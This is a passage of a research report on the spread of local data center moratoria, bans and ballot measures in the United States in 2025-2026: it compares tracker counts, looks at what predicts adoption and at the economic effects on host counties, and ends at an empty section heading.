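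Ohio has the most instruments with 35, followed by Michigan with 34, Georgia with 24, North Carolina with 19, Iowa with 12, and Indiana and Washington with 11 each. The ranking partly reflects earlier disputes over cryptocurrency mining. Ten of Washington's 11 instruments cover cryptocurrency, and four cover data centers. In North Carolina, ten of the 19 cover cryptocurrency, though most of those also cover data centers.

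The median moratorium lasts 365 days among the 154 texts from which Bommarito could extract a length in days. Those lengths range from 90 days to ten years, so the sample leaves out the shortest pauses, such as the 45-day ones that several California cities adopted. The median is also based on the original lengths, and extensions like DeKalb County's can make a pause last much longer.

A more serious problem is that many entries were only proposals. The paper's abstract states that 222 communities "have enacted" moratoria, but the body describes 222 instruments "enacted or proposed" in a little over 180 places. The paper's table marks about 60 entries as pending, while the project's website lists only 24 as pending or proposed, 148 as in force, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded. The table seems too cautious in some places. For example, it lists Chatham and Orange counties in North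 Carolina as pending, but News From The States reported that both had paused data center development. The number of moratoria adopted by the end of April was therefore probably between 160 and 200.

Michigan shows how much this can matter. Its 34 entries in April include 12 that are pending, a catch-all row for "other reported" moratoria, and a request in Detroit. Excluding these leaves 20. In May, News From The States reported that roughly 20 Michigan communities had a pause, not counting Huron County, which had just adopted one for three years. The match may be partly luck, since press counts go out of date quickly, but a reader who compared 34 in April with 20 in May would think the number of moratoria had fallen.

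### Why the trackers disagree

Several organizations have published counts since April. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* reports totals from trackers kept by the National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, and Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) presents figures from GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and sells the results to developers and others. The newsletter Interconnected's *fear of ai bubble could pop the bubble* gives totals from a dashboard that its writer built with the AI model Claude. Two press reports, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) and ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), also give counts. Tom's Hardware's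 *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Instruments adopted or proposed, including expired ones and some on other uses |
| Interconnected | April | 55 | Active local moratoria |
| Chang | June 30 | More than 300 | Bans and moratoria since 2023 |
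| Interconnected | Summer | 183 | Active moratoria |
| National League of Cities | August | At least 76 | Local governments that adopted or tried to adopt a moratorium or ban |
| Georgia Tech | August | Almost 40 | Local governments in Georgia that approved a moratorium |
| GatherGov | September 10 | 632, of which 270 adopted | Jurisdictions that took a formal step since January |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |
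| SemiAnalysis | October 17 | More than 300 | Local moratoria |

The main reason the totals differ is how far a proposal has to get before it is counted. GatherGov's total of 632 jurisdictions includes 232 that had only ordered a staff study or legal review. Its count of 270 adoptions is better for comparison with other totals, though it leaves out places that adopted a pause in 2025 and did not take it up again. GatherGov used a language model to sort meetings into stages. The four stages that should make up the 632 add up to 647, probably because some jurisdictions appear in two of them.

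Trackers also differ in whether they count expired moratoria. Bommarito lists 24 moratoria in Georgia but marks only 13 as active or extended, and the rest as replaced, expired or rescinded. A tracker that counts only active moratoria would therefore have shown roughly half as many for Georgia as one that counts every adoption. As more moratoria expire, the number in force could fall even while new places keep adopting them.

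Counts of places and counts of documents also differ, because one county can pass several resolutions. Larimer County, Colorado, passed a 30-day moratorium, then a six-month one, then a six-month extension, each in a separate resolution. Bommarito removed duplicate extensions but still lists Oliver County, North Dakota, three times, once for each phase of its moratorium. Some measures also cover land uses other than data centers. Boulder County (2026), in Colorado, scheduled a July hearing on a moratorium that applied to data centers and detention centers.

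Some of the gaps between counts come from missing cases. In April, Interconnected counted 55 moratoria in force, while Bommarito counted 148. In August, the National League of Cities found at least 76 attempts at moratoria nationwide, while Georgia Tech counted almost 40 approved in Georgia alone. Route Fifty notes that the League's list is not exhaustive. GatherGov names eight states with 20 or more jurisdictions in a formal process. Ohio, which ranks first in Bommarito's inventory, is not among them, probably because GatherGov monitors cities and counties, while 15 of Bommarito's 35 Ohio entries are townships.

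Growth is clearest where one source has counted the same thing twice. Interconnected's total more than tripled between April and the summer, though part of the increase may reflect more thorough tracking. GatherGov found that mentions of a "data center moratorium" in city and county meetings passed 100 a month in early 2026 and 800 a month by summer. In Georgia, Bommarito counted 24 adoptions by April, and Georgia Tech counted almost 40 by August. These are nearly the same measure, and they imply an increase of more than half in four months. Bommarito's inventory had no entries for Florida or New Jersey, but by September GatherGov had 37 Florida jurisdictions and 33 in New Jersey in a formal process.

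The latest national counts are nearly 500, reported by ABC 10 News on October 7, and more than 300, reported by SemiAnalysis ten days later. They can't both be complete counts of the same thing. If the higher count is right, the number of places that have adopted a moratorium or ban is roughly two and a half to three times its April level. Even the lower count implies an increase of more than half. Neither is a good measure of how much construction has stopped. SemiAnalysis expects delays to only three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with local moratoria.

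### The 2026 ballot measures

Voters began deciding directly on data center restrictions in April 2026. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a planned data center campus, they voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city creates a large tax incremental district. Cities use these districts to pay for development with the property taxes it later brings in. The measure applies to any large project, but backers saw it as a possible blueprint for opponents of AI infrastructure elsewhere, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, which had adopted a 45-day moratorium in January, approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Only another public vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*.

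When Port Washington voted, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, by the nonprofit election reference Ballotpedia, listed five local measures in four states for the year. By November, Ballotpedia had found at least 50 in 13 states, including 41 on the November 3 ballot. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favoring limits won 40 of those 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Including earlier elections, the side favoring limits had won 46 of 47 local votes by November 4.

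In 27 of those 40 results, voters approved measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and 12 partial ones. The other 13 were apparently defeats for proposals that would have helped data centers. Some measures in Illinois were only advisory. Sources disagree on what counts as a full ban. Bonatesta counts three in Ohio, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five places there that approved outright bans: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua.

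Like the moratoria, the measures were concentrated in a few states. Ohio had 21 and Illinois seven, together two-thirds of the total. Four Ohio cities (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. In March, organizers won permission to gather signatures for a proposed amendment to the state constitution with the same threshold. The four cities may therefore have drawn on the state campaign rather than on one another.

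The lopsided results probably overstate how strongly voters elsewhere would oppose data centers. More than half the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), and campaigners are most likely to collect signatures where opposition is already strong.

After the election, city councils mostly continued work they had started before it. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four cities, none of which had adopted a permanent ban by November 11. On November 9, Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, debated zoning rules for more than three hours that night and sent part of the package back to its planning commission. The Memphis council held a discussion but did not vote. It had passed a 135-day pause by 7–5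 on October 20, after an 18-month version failed in a 6–6 tie.

Only Boise, Idaho, adopted a new moratorium. Mayor Lauren McLean proposed it three days after the election, and the council approved it on November 10 with immediate effect. The city had no applications for the "mega data centers" the moratorium covers. McLean cited the lack of a statewide moratorium as a reason. Given the timing, the election may have encouraged the city, but Idaho had no data center measure on the ballot, and McLean could have planned the proposal before the results came in.

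### Clusters and jumps

The moratoria cluster geographically. All six of Bommarito's Tennessee entries are in three adjoining counties in the state's northeastern corner. Johnson City acted first, in June 2025, followed by Hawkins County in September, Bristol in October, Sullivan County in November and Washington County in March 2026. The sixth entry, in Jonesborough, was a proposal. In Ohio, five local governments southwest of Toledo acted between December 2025 and April 2026: the city of Waterville, Waterville Township, Maumee, Monclova Township and Providence Township.

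The moratoria spread from more than one starting point. Marshall County, Indiana, acted before any county in Georgia, and Michigan's moratoria began far from Atlanta. State borders also seem to have mattered. Florida and South Carolina had no entries by April 2026, even though Georgia had 24, some on the Florida line. Bommarito may have missed a few cases, but if officials simply reacted to the nearest moratorium, northern Florida should have been among the first places to follow. Something that stops at the state line, such as state law, a statewide news market or an association of county officials, probably helped shape the clusters.

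None of this proves that one county's vote caused another's. Developers look for sites near power lines and other data centers, so neighboring counties often receive proposals at about the same time, and Michigan's moratoria followed a burst of proposals. The clusters could have formed because counties were reacting to similar proposals rather than to each other, and a nationwide rise in proposals or news coverage could explain the acceleration in early 2026.

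Meeting records offer more direct evidence. GatherGov found references to another jurisdiction's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger in 88 of the 1,030 places where the subject had come up, or about 9 percent. The council in El Monte, California, referred to neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template. The matching length is weak evidence of copying, since California law sets 45 days as the first term for any such emergency measure. Commissioners in Gilchrist County, Florida, discussed Jackson County's permanent ban and asked their attorney to explore something similar.

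In the same records, some people cited more distant moratoria. Residents of Clinton, Iowa, cited Denver's, and commenters in Ottawa, Kansas, cited New York's statewide pause. A resident's comment is weaker evidence of influence than a commissioner's instruction to an attorney, because the council may ignore the comment. But 9 percent may be too low an estimate of influence, since an official can read about a neighbor's moratorium and never mention it at a meeting.

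Places with no data center proposal of their own, like Thomas County, Georgia, help show how moratoria spread only if officials had no reason to expect a proposal. San Marcos, Texas, banned data centers by a 4–3 council vote in June 2026, when nobody had proposed one inside the city. But developers had proposed at least two just outside it, so the council was responding to nearby projects as much as any county with an application on file.

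Florida went from almost no discussion of moratoria to 37 jurisdictions in a formal process within months, many of them in adjacent counties. Adhikari therefore calls the state "the cleanest natural experiment" in the data. A natural experiment, however, requires some counties to be exposed to a neighbor's ban for reasons unrelated to their own prospects of getting a data center. Adhikari gives no evidence of that in Florida, where sudden interest from developers could have set off the same discussions in adjacent counties.

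## What predicts which places restrict data centers next?

A newly announced data center project is the best-supported predictor that a county will soon adopt a restriction. Evidence that counties follow their neighbors is weaker, and there is no causal estimate for either relationship.

Many claims about what predicts restrictions come from cases like Hill County, a rural county southwest of Dallas, Texas. In May 2026, it paused data center construction for a year. Lee (2026), in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*, counts eight potential projects there. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that several developers had approached the county in the previous few weeks. One commissioner mentioned fears for the local water supply, and the vote came after hours of hostile testimony. Any of these could explain the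 pause, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered.

Separating them takes data on many counties, including those that adopted no restrictions. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026) appears to be the first event history study of data center restrictions. It matches 603 restrictions in 445 counties with 2,191 data center projects and follows counties month by month from January 2017 to October 2026. The restrictions come from an updated version of Bommarito's inventory. The study counts a county as an adopter if any government inside it, such as a city, adopts a restriction.

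### The months after an announcement

After a county's first recorded project announcement, its chance of adopting a first restriction in a given month was 0.89 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 0.53 to 1.25). Most of the increase came early. In the first six months it was 1.76 points a month, or roughly 10 points in total. That is a large increase for an event that otherwise happened about once in every 1,000 county-months. The overall estimate falls only slightly, to 0.81 points, when Miklian compares only counties in the same state and month, so a statewide boom or news story probably doesn't explain the increase.

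The link between data center announcements and restrictions is a correlation, not a causal estimate, though the timing is informative. Developers choose when to announce, sometimes after residents have already found out. Nine counties adopted a restriction before the month of the announcement, five of them in the two months just before it, perhaps because the plans had leaked.

A project announcement also doesn't reliably predict a restriction. Only 33 of the 274 counties with a dated announcement (12 percent) adopted their first restriction within six months, and 256 of the 445 adopting counties (57.5 percent) had no recorded project. Projects can still matter a great deal. About 27 percent of counties with a recorded project have adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of counties without one. Counties without a project make up most of the adopters because there are more than three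 times as many of them.

Miklian interprets restrictions adopted without a project as preparation for future proposals. Some surely were. Brooks County, Georgia, wanted time to gather facts about safety and regulation, and *Georgia Moratoria* identifies no specific project there. But Miklian's project list comes from public sources such as air-permit records, which can miss early inquiries like the ones Hill County received. Other counties may have reacted to a project just across the border. The share of restrictions adopted with no project in mind is therefore probably below 57.5 percent.

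### Outdated zoning and hurried drafting

Officials most often point to their zoning codes. Bommarito analyzed 348 moratorium texts, some of which cover solar, wind or battery storage rather than data centers. In 39.8 percent, officials cite a regulatory gap, meaning the local code has no category or standards for the new use. In 64.3 percent, they state an intent to study it. Fortune (2026) describes municipal boards trying to work out where data centers fit in their codes, and some places with no zoning.

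The reasons a government gives for a pause may not be its real ones. Courts are more likely to uphold a pause if the government uses the time for planning, so lawyers have an incentive to include a promise of a study even when a county only wants to block a project. Officials' later actions are more informative. Mason, Michigan, adopted a 90-day pause and lifted it in under five weeks, once the city had created a new zoning district for data centers, so the gap in its zoning rules was probably a real reason for the pause.

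Only case evidence suggests that an outdated code predicts restrictions. Bommarito's texts all come from places that acted, and many places that did not act presumably have old codes too. Codes also change slowly, so they can't explain why so many counties acted in 2026. An old code may matter mainly once a project arrives. Testing this would require recording which counties had data center rules before a project was announced, then comparing how often counties with and without them adopted a pause.

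The texts of these restrictions often lack basic provisions. Bommarito found that 58.9 percent do not define the use they restrict, 77.3 percent contain no exemptions, and only about one in five has the detailed findings that courts expect. Haste could explain these gaps, but so could emulation, since a county that copies a neighbor's one-page resolution also copies its omissions. Both may contribute, because officials in a hurry have the most to gain from borrowing a text. Some omissions may be deliberate, as when a board leaves out exemptions so that its pause will cover a project already under review.

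Comparing moratorium texts word by word would help show whether many lack the same clauses because officials copied other texts or because they drafted in haste. Researchers would first remove the language that state law requires or that local government lawyers use in every moratorium. They would then look for unusual phrases, shared mistakes and findings in the same order, and use adoption dates to establish which text came first. Copied texts would share distinctive wording even where officials had taken months to draft them, while texts that were only rushed would share little. If officials copied, matches should also be more common between neighboring counties, or between clients of the same attorney, than between other counties in the same state. The number of days between the first proposal and the vote would measure haste separately.

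Matching text wouldn't prove emulation in the strict sense, because a county might copy its neighbor's text after checking that the neighbor's pause had worked, which would be learning. Researchers would also need meeting records to distinguish the two.

### Bills, water, party and rural setting

Complaints about data centers are well documented. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, analyzed transcripts of 1,707 local government meetings at which data centers came up. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities each featured in about 25 to 40 percent of the meetings, and noise and traffic in 10 to 15 percent. But the analysis does not link these topics to votes, so we can't use it to determine whether a county where people worry about water is more likely to adopt a pause than one where they worry about noise.

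The evidence that rising electricity bills lead to restrictions comes from individual cases. Charlotte's council adopted its pause amid worries about rising electricity and water prices, according to Route Fifty. A winning candidate in Georgia's 2025 utility commission election said that voters' top concern was affordability, with data centers a very close second, according to a WIRED article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Bills seem to explain when a region acts better than they explain which county acts first. A utility usually spreads its costs over its whole service area, so neighboring counties with the same utility face much the same increase, whichever of them hosts the data center.

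The case evidence on water is mixed, since the same concern can lead to different kinds of action. Hill County's pause followed fears about the water supply. Darbro describes how, in Box Elder County, Utah, where people worried about a project's effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake, 6,000 people signed a letter opposing it and residents began seeking a referendum. Miklian's models don't include water supply, so they can't show whether dry counties are more likely to adopt restrictions.

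Party looks like a weak predictor of which places will restrict data centers. Miklian could match 38 places that voted on data centers in November 2026 to their 2024 presidential results. Donald Trump had won 29 of them and Kamala Harris nine, and the restrictive side won in all 38. The restrictive position received 79.7 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump took 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Harris took 64.7 percent. These correlations come from places where a measure had reached the ballot, so they don't show whether Republican or Democratic counties are quicker to act without one. The pattern also may not last. Megan Mullin, a public policy professor quoted by Grist, warns that partisanship tends to take over once an issue attracts broad political attention.

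Both rural and urban places, from farming townships to Denver, have restricted data centers, but there is no estimate of how much a rural setting affects the likelihood of restrictions. The best evidence comes from research on wind and solar power, which is also the closest comparison for the influence of neighbors.

### Do counties follow their neighbors?

Miklian tests whether a restriction in one county predicts restrictions in neighboring counties where the same opposition group is active. In the three months after a county adopted a restriction, these neighbors adopted a first restriction in five of 54 county-months, compared with a usual rate of about one in 900. But most of those 54 county-months probably fell in 2026, when adoption was rising almost everywhere. After controlling for state, month, the county's own projects and earlier adoptions by its neighbors, the estimated increase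 in the monthly chance of a first restriction is 5.76 percentage points, with an interval from −1.22 to 12.73.

That interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper's abstract still refers to "a strong proximity spillover effect", which is too confident for a result based on five adoptions. For counties that share a group but no border, the estimate is 1.41 points, and its interval also includes zero. Both estimates are positive, and a longer record might confirm them. But the model already controls for adoption by neighbors in general, so even a firm result would measure only what a shared group adds to the effect of being next door.

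The records of these groups are also unreliable. Language models checked source excerpts for 100 entries in the opposition tracker and found that the excerpts fully supported the named group in only seven entries and partially supported it in ten. Errors on this scale could easily hide a real connection between counties.

Studies of wind and solar restrictions can draw on more years and more adoptions than studies of data center restrictions. Ko, Dolšak and Prakash (2023), in *Wind turbines as new smokestacks*, followed 3,143 counties from 2010 to 2022. By 2022, 729 of them had restricted wind or solar facilities through minimum distances, noise or size limits, moratoria or bans. The table gives their estimates for wind, each holding the other factors constant.

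| Difference between two otherwise similar counties | Relative chance of adopting a wind restriction |
|---|---|
| Share of neighbors with a restriction one standard deviation higher (about 7.5 percentage points) | 1.13 times |
| Neighbors' average wind capacity one standard deviation higher | 1.34 times |
| County's own wind capacity one standard deviation higher | 1.22 times |
| More rural (75th percentile rather than 25th) | 1.13 times |
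| Income per person one standard deviation higher | 1.22 times |
| Republican vote share 10 points higher | 0.89 times |
| Unemployment rate 1 point higher | 0.84 times |
| State has a renewable energy mandate | 1.58 times |

When the share of neighbors with restrictions is 10 percentage points higher, a county's chance of adopting its own is about 17 percent higher for wind and 30 percent higher for solar. This is clearer evidence of a neighbor effect than anything available for data centers, but it is still a correlation. Ko and colleagues measured the wind and solar capacity that developers had built, not the projects they had proposed, so a wave of proposals across adjoining counties could produce the same pattern without any copying. Neighbors' turbines also predicted wind restrictions more strongly than neighbors' rules did, so some counties may have been reacting to what residents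 could see across the county line.

Lerner (2022), in *Local power*, studied 1,603 counties across 23 states and found that counties were more likely to adopt wind ordinances if their neighbors had adopted them, if their neighbors had approved wind farms, or if local officials had had more time to deal with wind developers. Rules tended to be stricter in counties whose neighbors had more wind farms.

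The findings on party and rural setting vary even within renewable energy. Ko and colleagues found that Democratic-leaning counties were somewhat more likely to restrict wind, while *Navigating Headwinds in the Green Energy Transition* (2025), a study of all 105 counties in Kansas, found no link between partisan voting and wind rules. Rural counties were more likely to restrict wind but not solar, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the height of turbines. Data centers are much lower than turbines but can be louder, so it's hard to say whether they should follow the pattern for wind or for solar.

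The different pace of adoption is another reason for caution in comparing data center restrictions with wind and solar restrictions. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Analysis* later counted 975 counties that restrict wind or solar, but those restrictions were adopted over well over a decade. A county considering a wind ordinance in 2018 could look at years of results from a neighbor's ordinance, while few counties considering a data center pause in 2026 had much of a record to examine.

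South Korea's restrictions on solar farms offer a comparison. From 2012 to 2020, 129 counties adopted minimum distances between solar farms and roads or homes. *Landscape Disruption and Perceived Urban Bias*, a dissertation with an event history analysis of 225 counties, identifies rural opposition to changes in the landscape as a main cause. Yet residents also compared their county with others. The Korea Times' *Back off* (2020) reports that Okcheon County cut its required distances to 100 meters, and residents were furious when they learned that neighboring Boeun and Yeongdong enforced 500 meters. This is direct evidence that a neighbor's rule mattered, and that its influence came through residents rather than through officials studying policy.

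### Activists, toolkits and professional networks

Residents may play the same role in the United States. Rauh and colleagues found that the tone was net positive by nearly 25 percentage points at meetings where only officials discussed data centers, but net negative by about 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. One count also found at least 142 organized groups by early 2025, and Data Center Frontier's *New Data Center Construction* notes that some are local chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club.

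However, counties don't always need organized opposition to adopt a restriction. Miklian identified 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. For 39 of them, the county had no recorded opposition before its first restriction. The records may miss small campaigns, but officials in some counties probably acted on their own initiative.

Restrictions may also spread through news coverage. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications, and seven weeks later Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own pause. Waterloo residents had pressed for the pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which would be enough to explain it without Linn County's example. Across the country, sharing a news website with a recent adopter had no clear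 effect on whether a place adopted a restriction. Counties where local media had covered a project by the month of its announcement were about as likely to adopt a restriction in the next five months as counties without such coverage (11 of 82, compared with 10 of 82).

In December 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch led more than 230 organizations in calling for a national moratorium. Local adoptions jumped over the next four months, but the rapid spread in Michigan had begun in November. The campaign also targeted Congress rather than county boards, so it may have done more to spread arguments than to spread ordinances. *The People Have Spoken* (2026), by the affiliated group Food & Water Action, stresses electricity bills, drinking water and noise, concerns residents were already raising at local meetings.

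The influence of toolkits should be easier to trace. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends pauses of at least 180 days and lists Coweta, Groton and Prince George's County as examples to follow. A rise in 180-day pauses after its publication would be consistent with its influence, though many places chose that length anyway. Bommarito's paper includes a 13-section model ordinance with a work plan for the study and a clause that ends the pause early if new rules take effect. If moratoria adopted after April 2026 combine these features in the same order, the model ordinance is a likely source.

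Professional networks share warnings about restrictions as well as examples of them. The National League of Cities describes its tracker as a way for cities to "learn from their peers", but it appeared only in August 2026, so it can't explain how restrictions spread before then. Law firms mostly write for developers. Perkins Coie (2026) explains that governments usually present moratoria as study periods, and WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* tells clients which legal challenges have been effective. But a county attorney who reads the same alert may advise the board to draft a pause more carefully, or not to adopt one at all.

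Few officials say on the record that they copied a neighbor. Coweta County's statement that it wanted to study other counties and the Gilchrist County commissioners' interest in Jackson County's ban are among the clearest examples. More often, we know only that one place acted after another. Baltimore's council president proposed a one-year pause after Baltimore County had adopted its own, but S&P Global does not say whether the county's vote influenced the proposal. In Rauh and colleagues' transcripts, data centers in other cities came up at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the meetings, more than twice as often as GatherGov found references to other places' moratoria. This suggests that people hear more about their neighbors' data centers than about their neighbors' laws.

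### Where localities lack the power to act

Virginia's experience suggests that demand for restrictions isn't enough to produce a moratorium. In September 2025 the state had more contested projects than any other, according to Heatmap News' *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*, but its courts don't allow local moratoria. The state supreme court ruled against Fairfax County in 1975 and, two years later, struck down Greene County's temporary zoning ordinance as arbitrary. Those rulings came decades before the AI boom, so they can't have been a response to data centers. The case for a causal effect is therefore stronger for legal authority than for the other predictors, although nobody has estimated the size of the effect.

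Loudoun County's board gained more control over data centers when it began requiring special permission for each one. Before that, data centers were a "by-right" use in some districts, so a developer who met the written standards could build without a board vote. Now the board can hear objections, attach conditions or refuse, but it still can't impose a pause, because Virginia law requires it to consider each application on its merits, according to a county statement quoted in Capstone's *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition*. Across the Potomac in Maryland, where the law is different, Montgomery County adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 25 megawatts or more, S&P Global reports.

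Pennsylvania's courts also bar local moratoria, and all the state's entries in Bommarito's inventory were still pending in April 2026. Residents have instead fought individual projects, as in East Vincent Township, where one resident asked the supervisors whether they would want a data center in their own backyards. A bill listed by the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research organization, would pause large data centers statewide for three years and let municipalities prohibit them.

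In Texas, cities have zoning power but counties generally lack it. An analysis from Caltech found similar public support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, yet only one Texas county had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. Legal authority may explain this difference, although the two states differ in many other ways. Uncertainty about the law may not deter local governments, since many Michigan townships adopted pauses even though they lack home rule and no state statute expressly allows moratoria.

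A lawsuit can end a restriction quickly. After Hill County adopted a moratorium, a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners unanimously rescinded it and replaced it with a development checklist, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. Other Texas counties can learn from that outcome too, so Hill County's moratorium may well have made another one less likely.

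## Does competition for investment slow data center bans or spread them?

Competition for investment can slow bans or spread them, depending on whether a data center leaves its host county better or worse off. When one county bans data centers, a rejected project may move to a neighboring county. The neighbor has a reason to stay open if the tax revenue would outweigh the noise and truck traffic, and a reason to adopt its own ban if it would not. Most estimates of the local payoff are modest, and whether it is positive probably depends on the tax deal, so counties may react differently. In May 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported on two townships that made opposite choices within a day of each other. Lowell Township, outside Grand Rapids, rejected a moratorium, and Meridian Township, near Lansing, adopted one for six months.

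### One developer and five counties

In a hypothetical example, a developer will build one data center in one of five counties, choosing at random among those that allow it. With no bans, each county has a 20 percent chance of getting the project. One ban raises each remaining county's chance to 25 percent, a second to 33 percent and a third to 50 percent. After a fourth ban, the last county is certain to get it.

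Suppose that hosting a data center costs a county $10 million more than it brings in, and that a ban costs $2.2 million in legal fees and staff time. With no bans, each of the five counties has a 20 percent chance of hosting, so its expected loss is $2 million, less than a ban costs. Then one county adopts a ban for reasons of its own. The expected loss in the other four rises to $2.5 million, so a second county adopts a ban, which gives the rest a stronger reason to do the same. Eventually all five have bans, and together they have spent $11 million to avoid a $10 million loss.

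Now suppose that hosting brings a net gain of $10 million, and that officials value a ban at $2.2 million because it would satisfy local opponents. With no bans, staying open is worth $2 million to each county, so one county adopts a ban. Staying open is then worth $2.5 million to each of the other four, so none of them follows. Only the sign of the payoff differs from the previous case, in which the first ban led to four more.

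Expectations can also start a cascade. In the first case, a county that expects the other four to ban data centers would ban them itself before any of the others did.

The effect shrinks quickly as the developer's options grow. If the developer were choosing among 500 counties, one ban would raise each other county's chance of getting the data center from 0.2 percent to 0.2004 percent, too little to influence anyone. Real developers need power, land and fiber-optic connections, so a ban should matter most to the few nearby counties with similar sites.

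### Costs that cross county lines

A ban protects a county from only some of a data center's harms. Noise and traffic stay near the site, and most of the property tax goes to the host, but electricity costs can spread across a whole grid. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that power supply costs in PJM, a grid region serving 65 million people in 13 states, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, cites a lower estimate that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, explains about half the rise in PJM's price for reserving power capacity. On either estimate, residents of a Pennsylvania township that bans data centers still help cover the power costs of data centers in Virginia.

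A data center's water use can also affect other counties. In East Texas, residents feared that a project by the developer Diode would draw on Cedar Creek Lake, which also supplies the Fort Worth area, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Diode later withdrew.

When counties share the costs of a data center, each has less reason to refuse it alone. Suppose the data center in the example adds $1 million to electricity bills in each of the five counties, wherever it is built. A county that refuses it still pays the $1 million if another county accepts it, but gets none of the tax revenue. The counties avoid the cost only if all five refuse, which gives them a reason to seek a state or regional rule.

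### What a host county gains

Developers tend to choose places that were already growing, so a simple comparison of counties with and without data centers overstates the benefits. Economists have tried several methods to correct for this.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, studied changes in about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020. They predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to a long-haul fiber node and its 1980 share of the nation's urban college population, combined with the growth of data center revenue abroad. A county's later prospects could not have influenced any of these. They then estimated how this predicted growth related to jobs and prices.

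Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, first studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a weighted average of counties that had none, weighted to match its earlier employment trend. They later revised the study to cover about 1,500 facilities and changed the comparison group to places where developers had announced and then canceled 52 projects. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, describe their own study, which compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none.

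| Estimate | Jobs | Wages | House prices | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues, for a roughly 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue | 3.9% more | County total 5.9% higher | 17.7 points more growth since 1995 | 0.9% higher |
| Yue and Zeng, longer-term effect of a first data center | 3.5% more | 5% higher | – | About 5% higher where measurable |
| Bahar and Wright, first results | 4–5% more | About 3% higher | No clear change | – |
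| Bahar and Wright's revision for Brookings | 100–200 more in a typical county | No change | 2–5% higher | – |

Bahar and Wright's revision considerably lowered their estimate of job gains. Their first results implied about 4,400 additional private-sector jobs in the median county after six years. The revised figure of 100 to 200 seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications, so a closer comparison is with their first estimate for the information sector alone, which was about 500 jobs. The new comparison with canceled sites is probably better, since those sites had also attracted developers. However, 52 projects is a small number, and if developers canceled some of them because the local economy was weakening, even the revised estimate would be too high.

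The estimates by Alvarez and colleagues are also less certain than they look. When they compared only counties within the same state, they could no longer distinguish the effects on total employment and electricity prices from zero. We would expect this for electricity prices if utilities spread the cost widely, but prices may also have risen in those states for other reasons. Places with many college graduates in 1980 have also grown for reasons unrelated to data centers. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the measure of college graduates with one based on terrain and access points to the fiber network. They still found gains in jobs and businesses, along with higher house prices, more water withdrawals and, later, higher electricity prices.

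Other evidence suggests that data centers can lower electricity bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data center capacity reduces residential prices by 3.5 percent, holding residential demand fixed. This can happen when a grid has spare power and a large customer pays part of the grid's fixed costs. Where power is scarce, as in the PJM grid, new demand can raise prices.

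Homeowners benefit most clearly. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that data centers generate nearly half of property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has helped the county cut residential property taxes by 38 percent since 2010. Renters may face higher housing costs, and workers in the host county gain little if the revised wage estimate is right. Wright told Straight Arrow that the jobs often go to people from outside the community, especially in rural areas. In satellite images, he sees bright light at the data center site that does not spread beyond it.

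The payoff also differs by place. Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, but that effects on jobs and wages were negligible in less populous ones. A rural county's gain therefore comes mostly from tax revenue, which a generous abatement can eliminate. The same proposal could benefit one county and hurt its neighbor if only the first negotiated full property taxes.

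### The tax-break race and the retreat from it

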